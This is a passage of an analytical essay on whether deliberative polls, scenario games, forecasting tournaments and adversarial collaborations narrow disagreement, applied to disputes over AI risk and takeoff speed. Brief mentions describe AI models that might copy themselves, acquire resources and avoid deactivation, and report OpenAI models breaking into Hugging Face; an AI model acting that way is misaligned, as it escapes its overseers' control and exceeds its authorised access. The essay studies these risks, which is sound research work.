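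The players receive a 20-page scientific assessment instead of a computer model. One player is an industry scientist who casts doubt on it, another wants sweeping action, and a third presents the evidence without taking a side. The others must decide whom to believe. The game therefore gives players practice weighing disputed evidence, whereas World Climate largely relies on the C-ROADS model to settle such disputes.

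Stokes and Selin surveyed 151 science students and 34 social science students at North American universities before and after play. Both groups did better on questions about where mercury comes from. Science students doubled their correct answers on how people become exposed to it, and social science students improved by half. Science students' rating of their own policy knowledge rose from 1.87 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5.

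Science students considered scientific uncertainty an important barrier to environmental treaties both before and after the game. Social science students rated it as more important after the game than before. One of them complained that the science "got lost in the negotiations" because it had no formal role in the process.

The study had no control group and a small sample of 34 social science students. Stokes and Selin chose mercury partly because students were unlikely to have a position on it already. That made learning easier to detect, but the results show little about people who start with firm opposing views.

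Agreement on an assessment allows a negotiation to proceed, but later events also showed that an accepted assessment can be wrong. In 2008, UN scientists put mercury emissions from small-scale gold mining at no more than about 500 tonnes a year and ranked it as the second-largest source. By 2013 their estimate was over 700 tonnes, which made gold mining the largest source. Negotiators who had concentrated on coal plants would have needed different measures for thousands of poor miners.

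### What an AI game would need

World Climate facilitators used the same materials and followed the same steps, so researchers could combine the results of 39 sessions. Researchers could also measure individual changes by matching each player's surveys from before and after the game. Some survey questions had correct answers, so researchers could count it as learning when more players understood why carbon dioxide keeps rising.

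Designers of AI games can copy the fixed procedure and the surveys, but they have no accepted model of consequences. Nobody can enter a treaty on AI training into a program and get a takeoff date that most experts would trust. Researchers can ask players how likely a fast takeoff is, but they can't call a change in the estimates learning, because nobody knows the right answer.

A computer model would be easier for both sides to trust if each team could set the disputed assumptions, as C-ROADS allows for the climate's response to carbon dioxide. Otherwise, players could distrust a model built by the other side as easily as they could distrust a facilitator. With adjustable assumptions, the organisers could test the same treaty under a sceptic's assumptions and a worried player's. If the treaty failed under both, the two players would have a reason to reject it without first agreeing on how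 fast AI will advance.

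## Deliberative polls: America in One Room and citizens' forums on AI

Unlike the World Climate studies, America in One Room, a weekend of political discussion in Dallas in September 2019, had a control group and measured how participants felt about their political opponents. It was a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin of Stanford University developed to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study and discuss it. A deliberative poll is not a scenario game, because nobody plays a role or faces the consequences of a decision, but it shows how far opponents converge when they just talk under good conditions. If a game brings them no closer than that, it is hard to justify as a way of reducing disagreement.

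### How the method works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. A polling organisation surveys a random sample of the public before anyone has seen any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic checks a briefing that gives the arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The organisers divide the participants at random into small groups. A trained moderator makes sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides, and gives no hint of his or her own view.
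4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without getting the briefing or joining the discussions. Participants never vote as a group or write a joint recommendation, because that might lead people to go along with the majority. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies, by contrast, have to agree on their advice.

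Discussion seems to be essential to changing opinions. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. A comparison group for an AI game should therefore both read and discuss the briefing. If the group only reads it, the game may have a larger effect just because its players talk to each other.

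### Republicans and Democrats in Dallas

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters for the weekend, and all but three completed it. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same time. From Thursday to Sunday the participants alternated between discussions in groups of about 13 and sessions with experts, each lasting 90 minutes. They covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

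Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 per cent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other. Most members of each party who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as their party's extreme group. After the weekend the parties were closer on 22 of the 26. The table gives average ratings for six of them.

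| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 before, 2.39 after | 7.05 before, 4.72 after | 3.75 before, 2.33 after |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 before, 1.84 after | 7.52 before, 5.72 after | 5.65 before, 3.88 after |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 before, 6.34 after | 3.26 before, 2.57 after | 5.05 before, 3.77 after |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 before, 3.51 after | 2.68 before, 1.35 after | 4.14 before, 2.16 after |
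| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 before, 8.56 after | 4.24 before, 6.15 after | 2.92 before, 2.41 after |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 before, 7.94 after | 3.49 before, 2.96 after | 4.59 before, 4.98 after |

The average gap between the parties across all 26 proposals fell by about a quarter, from 3.9 points before the weekend to 3.0 after it. That is a large drop for three days of talking, but the parties were still far apart.

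The two parties often converged by moving in the same direction, with one moving further than the other. On refugees, both moved against the proposal, Republicans further than Democrats. On the savings bond, both also moved against the proposal, but Democrats moved further, partly because they worried about the cost of such schemes. Both groups in World Climate moved towards the organisers' view, whereas opinion in Dallas shifted to the left in four of the five policy areas and to the right on the economy. The shift on the economy shows that the format does not always favour the left, though a conservative might still question the other four shifts.

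Democrats and Republicans who started at opposite ends of the scale, at 0 and 10, also moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since a person at 0 can only move up. But people in the control group who started at the ends had just as much room to move, and the convergence remained significant on every proposal after Fishkin and colleagues accounted for the control group's changes.

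Participants also felt warmer toward the other party. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, though both ratings were still cold. The control group's ratings barely changed. Participants with the most extreme opinions warmed more than moderates. Among the ten Republicans who had given the most extreme answers, the rating rose from 5 to 29, although ten people are too few to give a precise figure.

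Fishkin and colleagues explain the warmer feelings by drawing on research going back to the psychologist Gordon Allport in 1954. Contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice most reliably when the groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional support. In Dallas, Republicans and Democrats in the same group had to agree on questions for the experts. In most AI games, players share a task only with their own team. An organiser who wants AI sceptics and worried researchers to like each other more should therefore put them on the same team, even if opposing teams would make a livelier game.

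Participants had agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers, but they do not seem to have been unusually open to persuasion. Before the event, they and the controls gave almost the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them "have good reasons". However, participants filled in the second questionnaire just before they left, when the experience was fresh and they may have felt some loyalty to the group.

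### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports further surveys of both groups in July 2020, shortly before that November's presidential election, and after the election. The paper combines each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July, after months of an unusually bitter campaign, participants had moved much of the way back towards their original views. The long-term effect on their policy views, measured against the control group, seems to have disappeared.

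The two groups differed widely in voting, however. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points among the controls. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the controls, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and had learned more about which party controlled each house of Congress.

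The awakening probably explains only part of the difference in votes. If everyone chose between the two main candidates, a 24-point difference in the lead would mean about 12 in every 100 voters chose differently. Across the whole sample, changes in policy views over the weekend account for only about 2 percentage points of extra support for Biden, and the other parts of the awakening had no significant effect on whom people intended to vote for. Fishkin and colleagues also built a model from the control group's descriptions of themselves before the weekend. It predicted most participants' votes well, and underestimated support for Biden mainly among people with moderate policy views. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who was in each group.

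The return to old opinions matters less if the aim is to advise a government. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the useful result is what people think just after hearing both sides, and that nobody should expect memories to survive a year of one-sided news. This is a good defence of deliberative polls as consultation, but it does not help an organiser who hopes that one session of play will permanently change how people argue about AI. That organiser would do better to hold sessions shortly before a decision, or to repeat them.

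### When people who agree talk to each other

Discussion can also drive people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and separate groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, so the discussion may have seemed productive to them even as it widened the division between the cities.

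Psychologists call this group polarisation and have two main explanations for it. One is that people hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six people each know three arguments that a fast takeoff is likely, none of which the others know, and all know the same argument against it. After an hour of sharing, each person has gone from three arguments for and one against to 18 for and one against, although nobody has learned anything from outside the room. The other is that people seek the group's approval by stating the shared view a little more strongly than their neighbours.

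The results from Colorado and Dallas are compatible. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted in the *Yale Law Journal* that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and he attributed this to their distinctive setting, in which the organisers supply material on each issue. Dallas also had mixed groups and trained moderators, so comparing the two events cannot show which of these conditions mattered most.

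*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), a Finnish experiment, grouped people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, so that everyone in a group leaned the same way. The researchers then randomly assigned the groups to talk freely or to follow rules designed to encourage careful deliberation. Free discussion made the groups more extreme, while groups with the rules avoided polarisation. In an earlier Finnish experiment, people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even when they deliberated only with each other. They had received balanced facts, and a moderator had read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons.

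A well-run discussion can therefore prevent polarisation even if no opponents attend. But mixed groups are hard to assemble. In the immigration experiment, the people most opposed to immigration were the least likely to turn up, and organisers of AI events may have the same trouble with committed sceptics.

AI games draw most of their players from the AI field. This evidence suggests that a group of players who already fear a fast takeoff will probably leave more worried and more united, even if the game contained no new evidence. The scenario may strengthen the effect, because it describes one side's fears in detail without a comparable account of why they might be wrong.

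Role-playing could work in the opposite direction. A worried researcher who plays a chief executive has to argue for moving quickly, and may find the case better than she thought. But she has to come up with the arguments herself, and a real executive would probably know stronger ones. Organisers could find out which effect is larger by surveying players at like-minded and mixed tables before and after play and comparing the results.

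Scenario games could easily copy some of the safeguards. A sceptic could help write the briefing, and someone other than the umpire could lead the final discussion. Players could also complete a confidential questionnaire before that discussion, so that nobody adjusts their answers to suit the group.

### Citizens' forums on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used the method to ask the public about AI. With Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, it held a forum on generative AI for 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers participants' attitudes to technology and their use of AI chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme in the forums on chatbots and AI agents is that people accept many uses of chatbots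 as long as companies keep them properly informed.

The most recent of these forums, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as buying something or booking a trip. Meta organised it with Stanford and companies including Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to agents acting independently if users' privacy was protected and users had to give final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred to tell it about their culture themselves rather than have it guess from their language or location.

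The finding about final approval answers a conditional question. An enthusiast and a sceptic can both accept that an agent should ask before it spends money, even if they disagree about whether it will ever be reliable. But Meta's summary describes participants' views without giving figures for how far those views shifted, so it cannot show whether enthusiasts and sceptics came closer together. The participants met eight months before OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and they might be more cautious now.

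How the sponsors used the advice is less clear. Meta calls public consultation an important step and hopes other companies will follow its example, but its summary names no product or policy that changed because of the forum. Stanford CDDRL says the forum lets companies develop products that respond to considered public opinion, and Alice Siu of the Deliberative Democracy Lab has said more companies will join a forum in 2026. Anthropic used public advice more directly. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to gather principles for AI from about 1,000 people, then trained an experimental model on those principles. That exercise was not a deliberative poll, because participants voted on written statements online instead of meeting in moderated groups.

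Companies also influence the result by choosing the question. The forum on agents asked how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not yet release agents could say so in discussion, but the questions assumed that people would use them. Legislators can set a different agenda. In October 2025 Stanford held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI.

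These forums dealt with products and laws that people can already picture. A deliberative poll on takeoff speed would be harder to prepare, because the advisory committee would have to agree on a fair account of a future that its members expect to be completely different. If it did, a questionnaire that separated forecasts from conditional questions could show whether a weekend of discussion changed people's forecasts, their preferred policies or both.

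### Statements drafted by a machine

Because a weekend in a hotel for 500 people is expensive, Stanford also runs deliberations by video, with an automated moderator that can handle many small groups at once. Google DeepMind has gone further and used AI to write a group's agreement. Its system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and fair discussion can lead people to agree. Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

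Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to choose one. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

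Across the experiments, with 5,734 participants in total, people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than statements by human mediators. They preferred the machine's version 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over the 50 per cent expected by chance. Participants' opinions also tended to converge afterwards. The successful statements reflected the majority's view but included points from people who disagreed with it. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

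A system that searches for wording everyone will accept may produce a statement too vague to show real agreement. A person who expects a catastrophe in 2028 and one who doesn't could both endorse "Governments should prepare responsibly for advanced AI." To check whether they had agreed on anything, an organiser could then ask each of them what a government should do if AI began to do most AI research within a year. If their answers were as far apart as before, the statement would only have hidden their disagreement.

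Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did not talk to one another, so they missed the contact that seems to have warmed Republicans and Democrats to each other in Dallas. The machine also works from what people write without checking whether it is true, while a deliberative poll gives participants a briefing that people on several sides have checked. The machine might be more useful at the end of a deliberation or a game than as a replacement for one. Players who had spent four hours on the same scenario could use it to draft the points they agreed on, and then vote on each in secret.

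### Would officials move as citizens do?

Unlike the voters in Dallas, diplomats and ministers speak for institutions that have already taken a position. Fishkin and colleagues make a similar point about Congress, where party leaders pressure members who stray from the party line and activists threaten to run a rival against them in the next primary election. Over the weekend in Dallas, Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the United States illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 per cent. A Republican member of Congress who changed his mind in the same way would still have faced primary voters who had not taken part in the deliberations.

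Citizens' panels are therefore a poor guide to how a government will negotiate over AI. They can still affect what it is willing to propose, since officials care about what voters will accept. If a deliberative poll showed that voters in both parties favoured inspections of AI data centres after hearing the arguments, a legislator could cite it to defend supporting them. That defence would be weak, however, because most voters would not have heard those arguments, and an opponent could campaign on the cost.

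Officials also have private opinions that they may not reveal in discussion. Reporters were kept out of the CSIS exercise, but members of Congress could still hear one another. A confidential questionnaire would let officials answer more freely. It could ask each official what she thinks of a treaty and, separately, what she expects her ministry to accept. Suppose her own rating rises from 3 to 6 during a session, while her estimate of the ministry's position stays at 2. She might still argue against the treaty all afternoon, and notes of the discussion would show no change. The questionnaire would show that her own view had changed and that her ministry was now the obstacle. Six months later, researchers could ask her whether she had tried to change the ministry's position and, if so, what happened.

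## Experts who disagree about AI risk: forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations

Independent experts don't answer to a ministry, so they should find it easier than diplomats to change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has twice recruited people who disagree about AI risk and paid them to work through their differences. Both projects recorded forecasts about AI from people who had weeks or months to argue with informed opponents, though neither was a scenario game.

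### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts in related subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of predicting near-term events unusually well. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants also competed in teams for cash prizes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. An expert with a good argument about AI therefore had a reason to explain it clearly to the superforecasters.

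AI experts and superforecasters did not converge in their estimates of AI risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe of any kind, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other extinction risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

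Some readers blamed the tournament's conditions. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had almost forgotten that smart people could regard recent AI advances as hype, so he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. If they were right, better-prepared opponents with more time should have come closer to agreement.

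### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree on the questions that bear on their dispute. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Most were recommended by the effective altruism community and the funder, Open Philanthropy.

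The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and could question AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

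Participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The discussions may have contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI, which grew after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Because there was no control group, it is unclear how the other participants' forecasts would have changed without the discussions.

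The strict definition explains some of the gap, because killing everyone is harder than killing most people. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the groups were closer but still far apart, with medians of 1 and 32 per cent.

Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. The sceptics knew that the concerned group feared AI would seek power whatever goal its makers gave it, and the concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted long chains of theory without evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach, but 80 hours is already far more than any game allows.

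Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said that beliefs had not changed, and 41 per cent found the question too complicated for a simple answer. Some of those scholars had run studies together and learned when each theory held. The AI forecasters had no such evidence, and their best questions will not have answers until 2030.

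### Working out what a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the institute calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen, using the same rule of probability as in the example of Anna and Ben.

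One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The table shows the forecasts of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call by the aliases Blake and Yael. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this was the median pair for this question.

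| Forecast | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Yael's last figure follows from the others: (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4. To find the expected gap in 2030, the institute combined the pair's odds into a single probability for the discovery. Blake's 15 per cent is odds of 0.176 to 1, and Yael's 31.5 per cent is odds of 0.460 to 1. The square root of their product is 0.285, or a probability of about 22 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

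Answering the question, one of the best cruxes in the project, would remove only about one of the 22.7 points of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly larger reduction of 5.35 per cent, to 21.48 points, probably because they score cruxes on a logarithmic scale.

If the chance that METR finds the abilities is 31.5 per cent, as Yael believes, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to push her in one particular direction. With Blake's estimate of 15 per cent, the expected gap falls to 20.9. Resolving the crux should therefore narrow the gap only to the extent that Yael overestimates the chance of the discovery. If METR finds the abilities, the gap will grow to 30 points, since Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake; the median sceptic would go from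 0.1 to 1 per cent, but saw only a 1 per cent chance of making that change.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast if the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year or if the government required companies to test AI before release. A scenario game about an economic boom might therefore engage its players without addressing why these two groups disagree.

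Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk would fall to 6 per cent if three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI behave as people intend) halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics' estimate would rise to 1 per cent if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent or more. Participants may have reasoned that trusted colleagues would change their minds only if they had seen something new. Even so, a host trusted by only one side will find it hard to persuade the other.

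These estimates are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. In one question's scenario, AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such events at 37 per cent on the ten-minute version and 17 per cent on the hour-long version. The 17 per cent figure was lower than the estimate if the events had not happened. The wording may have differed between versions, but a disaster could plausibly raise or lower the risk, since it shows that AI is dangerous and may also frighten governments into acting.

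The groups agreed far more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of at least one severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was about how quickly change would come. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

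### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
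| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both expected too much of green technology, the experts more so. Across all participants, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' better forecasts about AI may not vindicate the people who worry about it. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

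Sceptics who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics have reason to rethink how soon AI will become powerful, but they need not change their view of extinction risk much. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 per cent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 per cent if it did not.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared leading AI systems with the median superforecaster on a continuing test, and found results more consistent with equality than with a lead for AI. The median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, according to an institute summary from February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a different account. Either way, another surprise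 about AI's abilities would do little to settle the argument about risk. One of the candidate cruxes in 2023 was about AI's forecasting skill, and a positive answer would have left the median sceptic's risk estimate at 0.2 per cent.

### Common ground between two opposed accounts

The *AI 2027* team has also looked for agreement with its best-known critics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as the scenario, April 2025, argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions need time to adopt it.

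In July 2025 members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, drafted a joint article, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Much of the article relies on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything faster and more cheaply.

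| Subject | What both sides accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong AGI | AI is a normal technology, and people move to other tasks as it takes over old ones | How soon this period will end |
| Strong AGI within ten years | The world would not be normal | Whether a laboratory could build it without long feedback from real use |
| Tests of AI ability | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
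| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and nobody should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would still work on superhuman AI |
| AI that improves AI | A rapid, secret gain in ability could be catastrophic | Whether automated research would lead to superintelligence |

The first two rows are conditional claims that each side can accept without giving up its forecast. When the article appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

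The second claim is weaker than it looks. If strong AGI can by definition do nearly everything better than people, agreeing that its arrival would be abnormal takes little more than accepting the definition. The two sides also understand the term differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think such ability depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design, so developers could not create it just by training larger models. They would take strong AGI within ten years as a sign that their whole account had failed, whereas *AI 2027* predicts roughly that outcome.

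The two sides agree more substantially on policy. Both want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry, and they oppose giving today's AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. These measures would do little harm if progress turns out to be slow. The list does not include a pause in AI development or a limit on training, the policies for which the two sides' different forecasts would matter most.

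They still disagree about much else. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the critics' claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that governments should give speculative risks low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find.

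The joint article offers some evidence that a detailed scenario can help opponents talk. *AI 2027* gave Narayanan and Kapoor specific claims to accept or reject, and their essay did the same for the *AI 2027* authors. But the agreement came from two days of conversation followed by careful drafting, and nobody surveyed the two sides beforehand, so they may have agreed about the near future all along. The *AI 2027* authors had pushed back their median dates by two to four years since April, but they attributed this to events and a better forecasting model.

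### Does learning the terms change minds?

Some experts may dismiss AI risk because they have never learned the ideas behind it, in which case a shared vocabulary might help. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, finds some support for this explanation. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors). Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

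Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The correlation cannot establish this, because people's views could instead influence what they read. Someone who already doubts that an off switch will work has more reason to read about oversight than someone who trusts it.

A person's job could also explain both whether they knew the term and whether they trusted the off switch. About 23 per cent of respondents, or roughly 26 people, knew the term, and 15 per cent of those, about four people, trusted the off switch. If ten of the 26 were AI safety researchers and none of those ten trusted it, then four of the other 16 did, or 25 per cent. Leaving out the safety researchers would then shrink the difference from 41 per cent from 26 points to 16. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety,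 so they had probably taken an interest in the risk before they learned all the vocabulary.

The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. By the same reasoning, taking a statistics course would make people less worried about AI, but few people would draw that conclusion.

Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three warning about technology and one a magazine article that left out existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The readings also presented arguments rather than teaching terms. To test the effect of vocabulary, researchers would have to teach the terms to a random half of a group, teach the other half something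 unrelated, and ask both about the off switch some weeks later.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration provide better evidence of the effect of familiarity. They read the literature, used terms such as "instrumental convergence" correctly when summarising their opponents' case, and ended with a median of 0.12 per cent. However, most were generalist forecasters, and machine-learning researchers might respond differently.

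A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect on newcomers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator, for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched before and after surveys from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

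| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. The median estimate rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two lowered their estimates, though two people are too few to show that experts tend to do so. Overall, the less people knew, the more likely they were to move towards the speaker's view.

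Kestin and Soares, unlike Field, found no significant link between familiarity and concern before the event. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more. The evening also made newcomers more confident, after about an hour with one main speaker.

Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Participants answered again straight after hearing the argument, and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. The event had no control group, and Soares co-wrote the evaluation of his own talk. To learn whether such an evening helps reconcile opponents, which is a different task from persuading newcomers, organisers would need committed sceptics in the audience and a second speaker to make their case.

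### Agreement without shared words, and the reverse

People who share a vocabulary, a premise or a policy position may not share the other two. In Field's survey, 63 per cent of experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", yet 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration argued that policy should be the same whether AI had a 1 per cent or a 25 per cent chance of killing 60 per cent of humanity, since both were far too high. That participant could support the same strict rules as someone whose forecast was 25 times as high.

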